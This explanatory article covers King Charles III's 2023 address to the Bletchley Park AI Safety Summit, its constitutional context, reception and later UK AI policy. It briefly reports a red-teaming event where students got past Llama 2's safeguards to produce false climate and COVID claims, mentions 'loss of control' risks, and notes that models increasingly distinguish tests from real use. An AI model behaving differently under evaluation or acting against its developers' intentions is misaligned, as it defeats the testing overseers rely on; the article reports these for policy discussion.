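# King Charles III's address on AI risks at Bletchley Park

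## The King's role and interests before the summit

King Charles III recorded the Bletchley address, a short video message, for the AI Safety Summit, the meeting of governments, AI companies and researchers at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. He ranked artificial intelligence among the greatest technological leaps in human history and urged countries to act together on its dangers. British monarchs seldom speak in public about a technology that governments have yet to decide how to regulate. In November 2025 the King gave a copy of the address to Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit*.

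### What a monarch may say in public

Britain has no single written constitution, and much of what binds the monarch is convention, meaning practice that everyone involved treats as obligatory. The most important convention here is political neutrality. *Ursula von der Leyen's visit to Windsor* (Carpenter, 2023) explains that the sovereign stays strictly out of politics by acting on ministers' advice when carrying out public functions. Despite the name, the King has to take this advice. In UK in Changing Europe's *The British Monarchy* (2023), Robert Hazell and Bob Morris quote a memorandum that Prime Minister Herbert Asquith wrote for George V in 1912, in which Asquith told the King that the Crown may have lost personal power by following its ministers but had gained shelter from party politics.

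A monarch keeps some influence. The Victorian writer Walter Bagehot listed three rights: to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. The King exercises them at a weekly meeting with the Prime Minister, where nobody takes notes. Jackson (2025), in *King Charles, the Speech from the Throne and the Constitutional Shift*, stresses that the three rights apply only in that private setting. The King needs his ministers' agreement to warn the public or a summit.

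The King's Speech, which opens each session of Parliament, is the clearest example of a monarch speaking for ministers. The government writes it, and the King reads out the laws that ministers intend to pass, by custom in a flat tone that doesn't reveal his own views, as the Institute for Government's *King's Speech* explains. When he announced in 2024 that "my Government" would ban exploitative working practices, he was stating government policy, not his opinion on employment law. The lines on AI that he read in the King's Speeches of 2023 and 2024 should be read the same way.

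When the King gives a message in his own voice, he speaks as "I" and can draw on his own interests and turns of phrase. But soon after the accession, Hazell, a constitutional scholar at University College London, told reporters that all the King's speeches are "written or vetted by the government", according to WCCB Charlotte's *Constitution Stops Charles Becoming Britain’s ‘Green’ King*. The monarchy's website, The Royal Family, describes the Christmas Broadcast as one of the rare occasions when Elizabeth II did not speak on government advice. She used the 1983 broadcast to talk about technology, telling viewers that "electronics cannot create comradeship; computers cannot generate compassion".

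By Hazell's rule, ministers either wrote or cleared the Bletchley address, unlike the Christmas Broadcast. They had good reason to welcome it, since the summit was their own event. Their approval protected the King constitutionally, but it also limits what anyone can infer about his private opinions. The address contains what both he and Rishi Sunak's government were willing to have him say, and an outsider cannot easily tell his views from the government's.

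A speech can compromise the King's neutrality even if a minister has approved it. In May 2025 the King opened Canada's Parliament with a speech that the Canadian Prime Minister's Office said was written "in collaboration with the Palace". He spoke for nearly half an hour, often as "we", and defended Canadian sovereignty while President Trump was threatening to annex the country. Jackson argues that the King made a public political statement and compromised his neutrality, regardless of who wrote the speech. His November 2023 speech on AI carried much less of this risk because the dangers of the technology had not become an issue that divided the main British parties.

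### Causes he brought to the throne

According to Hazell (2023), in *Future challenges for the monarchy*, the King has almost no discretion as head of state but a good deal more as head of the nation, his ceremonial role. In that role, he can choose which organisations to support, which places to visit and whom to invite to the palace. Hazell lists this convening power, the ability to bring influential people together without having authority over them, as one way Charles could continue to serve his old causes "without being outspoken about it".

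The environment is the oldest of those causes. He has campaigned on it for more than 50 years, according to the Royal Family's *The King will visit Dubai to attend COP28 UAE* (2023). As Prince of Wales he gave opening addresses at two United Nations climate conferences, COP21 in Paris in 2015 and COP26 in Glasgow in 2021. As King, he had to accept the Prime Minister's advice in October 2022 to stay away from COP27 in Egypt. One minister, Thérèse Coffey, suggested that the choice was his, which Hazell calls disingenuous. The position eased under Sunak, and the King attended COP28 in Dubai four weeks after the Bletchley address.

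Opinions differed on how far a king could go in speaking about climate change. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, thought it "perfectly acceptable" for a monarch to advocate climate action. The New Statesman (2022) warned that even climate change had become deeply politicised, and that a king who continued to speak his mind might no longer be a figure the country could unite behind.

As Prince, he had worked under looser rules. He often wrote to ministers about his concerns, and the press called his letters the "black spider" memos because of his handwriting. They became public only after a legal challenge. *The New 'Social Leadership Monarchy' Is Thriving* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the constitutional historian Vernon Bogdanor has defended this style of campaigning. The letters were private, and Charles dropped an issue once politicians took it up, so he remained neutral as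 heir.

His campaign against genetically modified crops fits that defence badly, because he conducted it in newspapers for at least ten years while ministers were deciding what to allow. In a *Daily Telegraph* article of June 1998 he argued that moving genes between unrelated species took humanity into territory that belonged to God. He also objected that nobody knew the long-term effects on health or the countryside, and that if a modified plant did harm in the wild, the pollution would reproduce itself and nobody could say how to clean it up or who would pay. Ten years later he told the same newspaper that the crops risked an unprecedented environmental disaster. The evidence since then has not supported his concerns about health. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research and found no substantiated sign that foods from these crops were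 riskier to eat than conventional ones.

These objections reflected a general view that he set out in *Harmony* (2010), written with the environmentalist Tony Juniper and the broadcaster Ian Skelly. *Harmony* argues that modern industrial societies have come to treat nature as a machine to take apart and use, and have lost an older sense that human beings belong to an order with its own patterns and limits. It traces this loss through farming, architecture, medicine and economics, and recommends designing with nature's cycles instead of overriding them. The book objects to technical power that has grown without a sense of its purpose, rather than to science itself, which makes the King's later interest in AI less surprising.

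Charles's interest in nanotechnology as Prince of Wales is the closest precedent for his Bletchley address. Nanotechnology is the making of materials and devices at the scale of billionths of a metre, where substances can behave differently than they do at larger scales. In the spring of 2003, British newspapers reported that he had asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to consider the technology's environmental and social risks. They linked his request to "grey goo", a scenario in which tiny self-copying robots get out of control and consume the planet, and many scientists were scornful.

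He replied in the *Independent on Sunday* in July 2004. He wrote that he had never used the phrase "grey goo" and did not believe that self-replicating robots would devour the Earth, an idea he said belonged in science fiction. He accepted that the field was ingenious and offered real benefits, but he wanted more attention to the hazards before products spread, and an answer on who would bear the risks and who would be liable if things went wrong.

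By then an official inquiry was nearly complete. The government had commissioned the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering in June 2003 to study the field, and they published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* at the end of July 2004. They concluded that most nanotechnologies posed no new risks to health or safety. The exception was loose manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes, which people might breathe in or which might escape into soil and water. They recommended that regulators treat these as new substances, even where the same chemical was already in use in larger form, and that industry avoid releasing them into the environment as far as possible until more was known. They found no evidence that anyone could build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. The academies therefore dismissed the scenario that the press had attributed to the Prince, but they shared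 much of the concern he had actually expressed.

He also knew the summit venue. As Prince of Wales he had toured Bletchley Park, the country house north-west of London where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. The Royal Family's *A speech by HRH The Prince of Wales at Bletchley Park, Buckinghamshire* records his speech there. He met veterans, including Mavis Batey, who had helped to break the Italian naval code before a battle in which his father served. He admired the working replicas of the Bombe and Colossus, two wartime codebreaking machines that enthusiasts had spent 13 or 14 years rebuilding. He talked mostly about conservation, praising those who had saved the site from demolition, and did not discuss the future of computing.

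### The summit and its Declaration

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, during a visit to Washington. A week earlier, dozens of leading AI experts had signed a public warning that placed the danger from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* cites the warning as one reason for the summit. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street in May. He argued that AI was advancing very fast and that no country could make it safe alone.

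Sunak also had a national interest in the summit. The same announcement emphasises the AI sector's £3.7 billion contribution to the British economy, its 50,000 jobs and the freedom to act quickly that ministers credited to Brexit. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reports that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation. These interests do not make the concern about safety insincere, but they help explain why a government promoting a summit would want the King on the programme.

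Ministers chose Bletchley Park for its history. Alan Turing, whose work there helped to break the German Enigma cipher, later asked whether machines could think. The UK government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November* also names two of his fellow codebreakers, Jack Good and Donald Michie, who went on to write at length about AI. Good is the more relevant of the two to a meeting on safety because in 1965 he described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine cleverer than any person designs a still cleverer one, and so on.

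The organisers kept the meeting small, at about 100 participants. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) list of confirmed attendees has 27 governments besides the host, including China and the United States, along with seven multilateral organisations, 46 universities, research bodies and civil society groups, and 40 companies and industry bodies. Half of the 40 were headquartered in the United States. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as the Chinese firms Alibaba and Tencent. The Royal Society, which had examined the nanotechnology question two decades before, attended and ran one of four official preparatory events.

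The summit's subject was "frontier AI". *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. The government singled out two dangers: misuse, such as using a model to help plan a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, where an advanced system acts against the values and intentions of the people who built it. It left bias, misinformation and mass automation to national governments and to other bodies, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe.

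That choice drew criticism before the summit. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, objected that a definition of safety based on extreme risks would leave every existing system outside international oversight, despite ample evidence that AI had already caused harm. *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that the institute's associate director, Andrew Strait, had called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term". Strait was criticising an industry definition that covered only models exceeding the best in existence, and so excluded every current product. The government's wording, "match or exceed", included the leading existing models but still left out ordinary algorithms that had wrongly refused people jobs or benefits.

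On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The main achievement was getting both China and the United States to support one text on AI risk. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories recognise a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and name cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of special concern. They place a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of these systems, and encourage them to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous abilities. The signatories plan to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in response, country by country. They also agreed to meet again in 2024.

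The Declaration places no binding duty on its signatories. It creates no regulator, sets no deadline and does not limit what companies may build. Its commitments are qualified by phrases such as "as appropriate" and a reminder that national approaches may differ. It does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", although a warning about extinction had helped to prompt the summit. Critics of the summit's narrow agenda could find some comfort in the passages on fairness, privacy and bias. The signatories agreed that each of these "needs to be addressed" but did not say how.

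The Bletchley Declaration mentions climate change only in a list of fields where AI might be useful. It does not include the idea at the centre of the King's message, that AI risk should be treated with the same urgency as climate change. Sunak had already used that idea, however. According to the Global Government Forum's *UK to host global AI safety summit* (2023), he said in June that world leaders should see AI through the same humanitarian lens as climate change and bring to it "that same spirit of urgency".

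## What the King said at Bletchley Park

The King recorded the Bletchley address at Buckingham Palace before leaving for a state visit to Kenya. The organisers played it as proceedings began on the morning of 1 November 2023, according to the government announcement in ADS's *Countries agree to safe AI development in Bletchley Declaration*. The Independent's *King Charles says AI could ‘completely transform life as we know it’* called it a "surprise" speech. Elston (2023) quoted it at length for the Press Association in *King warns of urgent need to ‘combat significant risks of powerful AI’*, and other outlets carried a few lines that Elston left out.

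### The argument in order

The King began by saying, as his own judgement, that the world was witnessing "one of the greatest technological leaps in the history of human endeavour". He then ranked AI with fire, electricity, the World Wide Web and the splitting of the atom, but attributed this comparison to "many of the greatest thinkers of our age", whom he did not name. Six days earlier, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, had said he believed AI would change the world as much as industrialisation, electric power or the internet had done. Because the King attributed his comparison to others, he has less to defend if it turns out to be wrong.

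The King then turned to the benefits. He said AI might help to treat "and perhaps even cure" cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's. It might also help us reach net zero sooner, the point at which people add no more greenhouse gas to the air than they remove, and open an era of "potentially limitless clean, green energy". Ministers were already making similar promises. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden told the United Nations General Assembly that the AI models then in development could deliver the energy efficiency "needed to beat climate change" and detect signs of chronic disease. Clean energy is one of the King's own causes, but since ministers were also promoting it, we can infer little about who added it to the address.

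He said that to realise these benefits, "we must work together on combating its significant risks too". On this view, safety is the way to get the benefits of AI, so nobody has to choose between the two. Sunak had argued the same when he said that "the future of AI is safe AI". Governments and companies can easily accept this position, partly because it does not address cases in which a precaution would delay a useful product.

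The King also attributed his most striking line about danger to others, saying that AI was advancing towards models that "some predict could surpass human abilities, even human understanding". Dowden had gone further at the United Nations, describing a frontier AI that surpasses our collective intelligence and defies our understanding. The King did say in his own voice that there was "a clear imperative" to ensure that the technology "remains safe and secure". The word "remains" implies that the AI of 2023 was already safe, which critics of the summit's agenda, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, disputed.

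The King said that transitions like this one always bring "profound challenges, especially in preparing for unintended consequences", a worry he had raised years before about modified crops and nanotechnology. He was more specific about the duties of "those with responsibility", who he said had to protect people's privacy and livelihoods, secure democracies from harm and make sure that everyone shares the benefits. He linked privacy and livelihoods to psychological as well as economic well-being. The organisers had left jobs and misinformation largely to other bodies, so his list was closer to the critics' concerns than to the agenda of the meeting he was opening. He did not say who "those with responsibility" were or what they should do if the duties conflicted.

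Finally, he turned to cooperation. Fox News' *King Charles III addresses Bletchley Park AI summit* (2023) quotes him as saying that "AI does not respect international boundaries". Sunak had said nearly the same thing the week before, that "AI does not respect borders". The King asked countries to address the risks "with a sense of urgency, unity and collective strength", and thanked the delegates for laying the foundation of a consensus that would make AI "a force for good in this world".

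Much of this was standard official language. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, studied the Bletchley Declaration and texts agreed by governments in bodies such as the United Nations, the OECD and the G7. He found that governments repeatedly describe AI as the start of a new era, treat its arrival as inevitable, and pair every opportunity with a risk. The King did all three. The second matters most for policy, because a government that regards AI as inevitable will discuss how to manage it and seldom whether to build it.

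Ministers had to clear the King's text, which may help explain what he left out. In the published quotations he does not mention extinction, although Sunak had quoted the experts' extinction warning in full on 26 October and had spoken of humanity losing control of a "super intelligence". Sunak had added that people need not lose sleep over this and that some experts thought it would never happen. The King also does not mention a pause in development, which a widely signed open letter had demanded in March, or name any law, treaty or regulator. Sunak's policy was "not to rush to regulate", so a royal request for legislation would have contradicted his ministers.

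### The case for comparing AI with climate change

The King offered only one model for cooperation on AI, the international effort on climate change. According to Global Village Space's *King Charles Calls for Urgency and Unity in Addressing AI Risks*, he stressed the need for conversations across societies, governments, civil society and the private sector. Nordot quotes him as then saying, "That is how the international community has sought to tackle climate change". He said countries should "similarly" address the risks of AI. He was comparing ways of working together, and did not claim that the two dangers were equally large or certain. He also said only that the international community had "sought to tackle" climate change, not that it had succeeded.

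The two problems do have a common structure. Carbon dioxide from one country warms all the others, and people anywhere can use a model that a company in one country has released. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists three shared features: a need for global coordination, risks that extend far into the future, and a conflict between immediate economic interests and collective safety. This conflict tempts countries and companies to delay precautions. A country that cuts its emissions pays the cost itself but shares the benefit with everyone. Similarly, an AI company that holds back a model for further testing may lose customers to its rivals, while the whole public benefits. Sunak similarly said that developers had incentives "to compete to build the best models, quickest" and should not mark their own homework.

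Climate policy also offered an institution to copy. The United Nations established the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to review what scientists know about the climate, the effects of climate change and the possible responses. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), the IPCC's scientists divide into three working groups, which cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and ways to reduce emissions. They also produce a summary for policymakers, which governments endorse. Negotiators in the UN climate talks are not supposed to reopen its findings, which gives the summary what the paper calls a "perceived binding force". Countries therefore start from the same facts, though they can still disagree about who should cut emissions and by how much.

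In the 26 October speech, Sunak said that AI policy should "take inspiration" from the IPCC, and proposed a global panel of experts to publish a "State of AI Science" report. In July, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) had already described a Commission on Frontier AI that would bring experts together to build scientific consensus, with the IPCC, its counterpart for biodiversity and the panel that studies the ozone layer as possible models. On the summit's second day, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced that the countries present had agreed to the proposal and had each committed to nominate experts. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, would chair the first report.

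The IPCC assesses evidence, while governments are responsible for cutting emissions and negotiate under the UN climate convention of 1992 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. Sunak copied the scientific part of this system but proposed no equivalent of the treaties. The comparison still has supporters. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) treats the IPCC as a blueprint for AI and also draws lessons from nuclear safety, trade and public health, including how to make countries comply.

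### Where the comparison weakens

AI should be an easier problem than climate change in one respect, because only a small number of companies build frontier AI, while almost everyone on Earth contributes to greenhouse gas emissions. Sunak could invite most of the leading developers to Bletchley Park, and some had already given his government privileged access to their models. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, however, describes the actors in AI as more diverse than those in climate policy. This is plausible for AI as a whole, since many firms adapt and sell the technology, but less so for the frontier models the summit was about.

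The lack of scientific agreement is a more serious difficulty. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is probably the greatest success in environmental diplomacy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes its success to a clear consensus on the danger, the existence of alternative technologies, and money and technology for developing countries. There was no such consensus about AI in 2023, as Sunak acknowledged when he spoke of "a real debate" over extreme risks.

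AI also lacks an obvious substitute. A power company can switch from coal to wind and still sell the same electricity, but the hazard in AI often comes from the ability customers are paying for. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both engineers who repair them and criminals who exploit them. Developers can add safeguards, but they cannot always remove the danger without also removing the useful ability.

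AI also changes too fast for a schedule like the IPCC's. Six or seven years can pass between the IPCC's main assessments, which is tolerable because the climate changes over decades. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported in February that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. By December the leading models were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so even an annual report on AI can go out of date before work starts on the next one.

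Rivalry between states may be the hardest obstacle. Climate negotiators face it too, since the United States and China are the two largest emitters as well as the leading powers in AI. But slowing work on AI might leave a rival with better weapons, a risk that burning less coal doesn't carry. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition in general but warn of arms-race dynamics in its military uses. Some of them look to nuclear institutions for a model. The King had also mentioned the splitting of the atom, but only to convey AI's importance. Nuclear agreements often rely on inspections of a limited number of facilities, an approach that suits an industry with few developers better than national climate pledges do. Private companies play a much larger part in AI, though, and several proposals in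 the same literature combine features of nuclear, climate and aviation bodies.

Relations between the US and China have both worsened and improved since then. In July 2026, Brookings' briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) concluded that the two countries were moving further apart. By late September, according to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the two governments had begun a dialogue on AI, after a month in which world leaders discussed the technology at the United Nations and during Xi Jinping's three-day visit to the White House.

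The King supplied another objection himself a month later in Dubai, in an address the Palace published as *A speech by His Majesty The King at the opening of COP28*. It was far bleaker than his words on AI. He said the world remained "dreadfully far off track" and that, after decades of attention to the problem, the air held 30 per cent more carbon dioxide and almost 40 per cent more methane. He said he had spent much of his life warning of "existential threats" from climate change and the loss of species, a phrase he had not applied to AI. He also asked how to strengthen multilateral organisations, which countries had set up "at a different time for different challenges".

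So it is odd that he held up the climate effort as an example. A more generous reading is that he was advising countries to organise early, before the damage is widespread and powerful industries depend on the status quo, though the quoted passages of the Bletchley address do not say this. A listener who knew only those passages would have thought international climate action was a model to follow, and would not have known how badly the King thought it was going.

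### The International AI Safety Report

Sunak's panel, which became the International AI Safety Report, is a practical test of the analogy. The report's first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The project started quickly and has worked as a way of gathering evidence.

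Unlike the IPCC, the report gave Bengio and his colleagues full discretion over its content. Advisers nominated by governments give only technical comments, and the report makes no specific policy recommendations. This independence protects it from a weakness that *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) identifies in the climate panel, where the search for consensus has exposed scientists to pressure from governments that prefer conservative estimates of risk. Participants in the workshop behind that paper saw the appeal of an IPCC for AI, but expected it to face similar pressure because frontier developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their systems. The report's independence also means that no government has endorsed its findings, so any government can ignore them without contradicting itself.

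Participation is also narrower than Sunak announced. The published list of those who nominated advisers includes China but not the United States, home of most of the leading developers. American companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, did take part as reviewers. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and no longer covers bias, environmental impacts, copyright or privacy. Privacy was the first thing the King had asked leaders to protect. The report retains chapters on labour markets and manipulation, which bear on his concerns about livelihoods and democracy.

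Bengio and colleagues made the narrower choice partly to avoid duplicating the work of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has a much broader remit. Bengio co-chairs that panel with Maria Ressa. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, days before a UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned in the press release that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Bengio and colleagues call a similar problem the "evidence dilemma": early rules may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Governments faced this dilemma over climate policy as well, but they had longer to resolve it.

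The climate analogy has held up fairly well for science but poorly for action. The UN climate convention came four years after the IPCC was founded. Three years after Bletchley, governments have two scientific panels on AI but no comparable worldwide treaty. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models, and a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into legal requirements. But Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage the risks were still voluntary, and that reliable testing before release had become harder because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

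## Reception of the address and the King's Speeches of 2023 and 2024

### How the press and the government used the address

Several outlets reported the Bletchley address in identical words because they ran the same story by Laura Elston, who covers the royal family for the Press Association, a news agency. The Independent's headline included "significant risks", and a radio company's website used the headline *King warns of 'A.I. risk' at Bletchley summit*. The Gibraltar Chronicle also carried the story. The comparison with fire did not appear until the third paragraph, and none of these headlines mentioned it. Fox News opened with the King's call for "urgency, unity and collective strength".

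Some editors found the very fact that the King had spoken newsworthy. The Independent had called the speech a surprise, and an Australian magazine ran the headline *The unexpected voice speaking out about the threat of AI*. The magazine did not explain why the voice was unexpected or discuss whether a king should speak on the subject.

Reporters who paraphrased the King tended to make him sound more alarmed than he was. Elston wrote that the King said the speed of AI's advance could surpass even human understanding, but he had attributed this prediction about future models to others, saying "some predict" it. Women's Weekly listed AI's potential to "completely transform life as we know it" among the risks, though he had used those words to introduce cures for disease and clean energy. Nordot reported a warning that humanity must tackle AI "before it is too late", a phrase that does not appear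 in the published quotations.

Reporters who covered the summit as a political event gave the King much less space. Satariano and Specia gave the address one paragraph in *Global leaders warn AI could cause ‘catastrophic’ harm* and quoted two sentences of it. The Associated Press's closing report on the summit, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance in favor of humanity* (Kinnard, 2023), does not mention the King, although it quotes Elon Musk and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who compared the threat from AI to Nazism.

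The government put the address at the end of its announcement of the Bletchley Declaration, after statements from Sunak, two of his ministers, France and South Korea. Ministers used the parts of the address that supported their own message. The announcement, as reprinted by ADS, a trade body for aerospace and defence companies, includes the King's hopes for medicine, his "clear imperative" to keep AI safe and his appeal for international coordination, but omits his remark about models surpassing human understanding and his list of duties for "those with responsibility".

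Direct criticism of the address is scarce. None of these reports quotes anyone who disputed its content or objected to a monarch speaking about AI. Fox News was sceptical about the summit and accused Musk of making "wild claims" about extinction, but it quoted the King at length without criticising him. In 2003, by contrast, many scientists scorned his reported worries about nanotechnology. The lack of criticism is only weak evidence that people agreed with him, since most of these writers relayed the text without assessing it.

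### The dispute over which risks mattered

Many people criticised the summit, mostly for its choice of risks. On the day the organisers played the King's message, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London calling for action on the "full spectrum" of AI risks. According to The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle ‘full spectrum’ of AI risks*, these included bias, discrimination and the spread of disinformation. Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI risks* (2023) also quotes her warning of cyberattacks "beyond anything we have seen before", but she objected to reserving the word "existential" for such events. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she asked whether it was not existential for an elderly man when a faulty algorithm removed him from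 his health plan, or for a family when biased facial recognition put a young father in prison.

Harris announced a US AI safety institute to draw up standards for testing models, and presented the Biden administration's actions as an example to other nations. Kinnard noted that Britain had no plans for specific AI legislation.

Britain's four national academies, which cover medicine, engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science as a whole, took a middle position after the summit. In the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, they welcomed the progress made at Bletchley Park and asked for systems to deal with both the immediate effects on "people's lives and livelihoods" and longer-term concerns about existential risk. They wanted present harms addressed partly for a practical reason, which was that such harms can erode trust and make people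 slow to adopt technology even where it would help them. They also wanted the public involved from the outset.

Adrian Smith, president of the Royal Society, was blunter in his own article. He warned that hype about existential risk could distract from problems already known to need attention, including digital privacy, biased decision-making tools, online misinformation and the effects on work. He could point to a Royal Society meeting the week before the summit, where postgraduate students in health and climate science spent a few hours trying to get past the safeguards of Llama 2, a model Meta had released openly. They got it to produce false scientific claims about climate change and COVID-19 that someone could easily have spread online.

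In King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), the computer scientist Peta Masters argued that leading AI developers gain from exaggerating both the powers and the dangers of their products, because this keeps them "in the driver's seat" when governments make decisions. Juan Grigera, who works on international development, called the closed-door summit a missed opportunity because it had excluded the workers and communities most affected by AI. But their colleague Raquel Iniesta, a statistician, thought the meeting had beaten expectations for a first summit, and praised the agreement that developers should test advanced models thoroughly before release.

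Masters's suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how dangerous frontier AI is. A warning can be true even if a company profits from it, and many of the people warning about extinction in 2023 were academics with no product to sell. Her argument supports independent testing better than it supports ignoring the larger risks.

The King's list of duties overlaps with much of this criticism. Privacy, livelihoods and the protection of democracy cover most of the concerns Adrian Smith raised, and the academies, like the King, wanted the benefits to reach everyone. But the published quotations do not mention bias or discrimination, which were central to Harris's case, and he gave no examples of people whom AI had already harmed. He also spoke of models that might surpass human understanding, so each side could find some support in the address. He never said who "those with responsibility"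 were, so his words are equally consistent with leaving the work to companies, which Masters feared, and with regulating them. Neither the academies nor the King's College researchers commented on the address, so their criticism of the summit should not be read as criticism of the King.

### AI in the King's Speeches of 2023 and 2024

On 7 November 2023, six days after the organisers played the Bletchley address, the King read out Sunak's plans for the new session of Parliament. *The King's Speech 2023* (2023) has one sentence on artificial intelligence, which promises that Britain will "continue to lead international discussions to ensure that Artificial Intelligence is developed safely". Elsewhere it promises to "encourage innovation in technologies such as machine learning". Neither passage announces a bill or places any duty on an AI company.

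In August the Commons science committee had called for "a tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the new session. The King's Speech included no such bill, and the committee regretted the omission in a statement that Wired-Gov published as *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023). The omission was more serious because, as the Institute for Government pointed out, this was likely to be the last session before a general election. Sunak argued that a government should understand AI before regulating it. Mercedes Bunz, another of the King's College researchers, replied that British authorities were already trying out these poorly understood systems on citizens, for example in policing.

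Labour won the election of 4 July 2024, and on 17 July the King read out a different policy. In *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), Keir Starmer's ministers promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and so impose duties on developers of the most powerful AI systems. Edwards and Bond's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* connects this to the "binding regulation" promised in Labour's manifesto.

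The pledge went further than Sunak had gone, but it left ministers a lot of room because it promised only to "seek to establish" legislation, and the word "appropriate" left the content open. The speech named no AI bill and gave no date for one, although it announced more than 35 bills on other subjects, by Reuters' count. Euronews (2024) reported that many people had expected an AI bill that day. UKTN (2024) concluded that the sentence was not an explicit commitment to introduce one, though it was still a departure from the Conservatives' wait-and-see approach. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) welcomed the pledge and asked for a bill "as soon as is practicable".

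The pledge also covered only developers of the most powerful models, much as the Bletchley summit had. It would not have helped the man in Harris's example, who lost his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, unless that algorithm was a frontier model. The duties the King listed in his Bletchley address were broader than the law he later announced.

The government writes the King's Speeches, as the law firm Freshfields reminded its clients in *King's Speech 2026* (2026), so their wording is not evidence of what the King thinks. In the 2023 speech, for example, he announced a bill to support the licensing of new oil and gas fields, three weeks before he gave a bleak address on the climate at COP28. Similarly, the speeches do not show that he opposed an AI law in 2023 and had come to support one by July 2024.

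### What became of the promised law

No bill followed. The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, came 22 months after the pledge and did not mention artificial intelligence (*The King's Speech 2026*, 2026). Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, called the missing bill a notable omission from a programme full of other digital measures. One of those measures, the Regulating for Growth Bill, would instead let firms run controlled trials of AI tools with lighter safeguards than usual, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth*.

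By the autumn Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as Prime Minister, and pressure for a law was growing in Parliament. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which called for a new AI law and an oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole supply chain, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Nine days later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the chair of another committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

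Ministers eventually chose to amend an existing bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and water supplies. In his statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Narayan told Parliament on 12 October that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against AI-driven attacks and loss of control, for example through near-miss reporting. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

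The government tabled an amendment a week later. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it would help officials learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the detail left to later regulations. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thought it went much further, giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Even on Smith's reading, the amendment would give ministers optional powers, whereas the 2024 pledge was to place requirements directly on developers.

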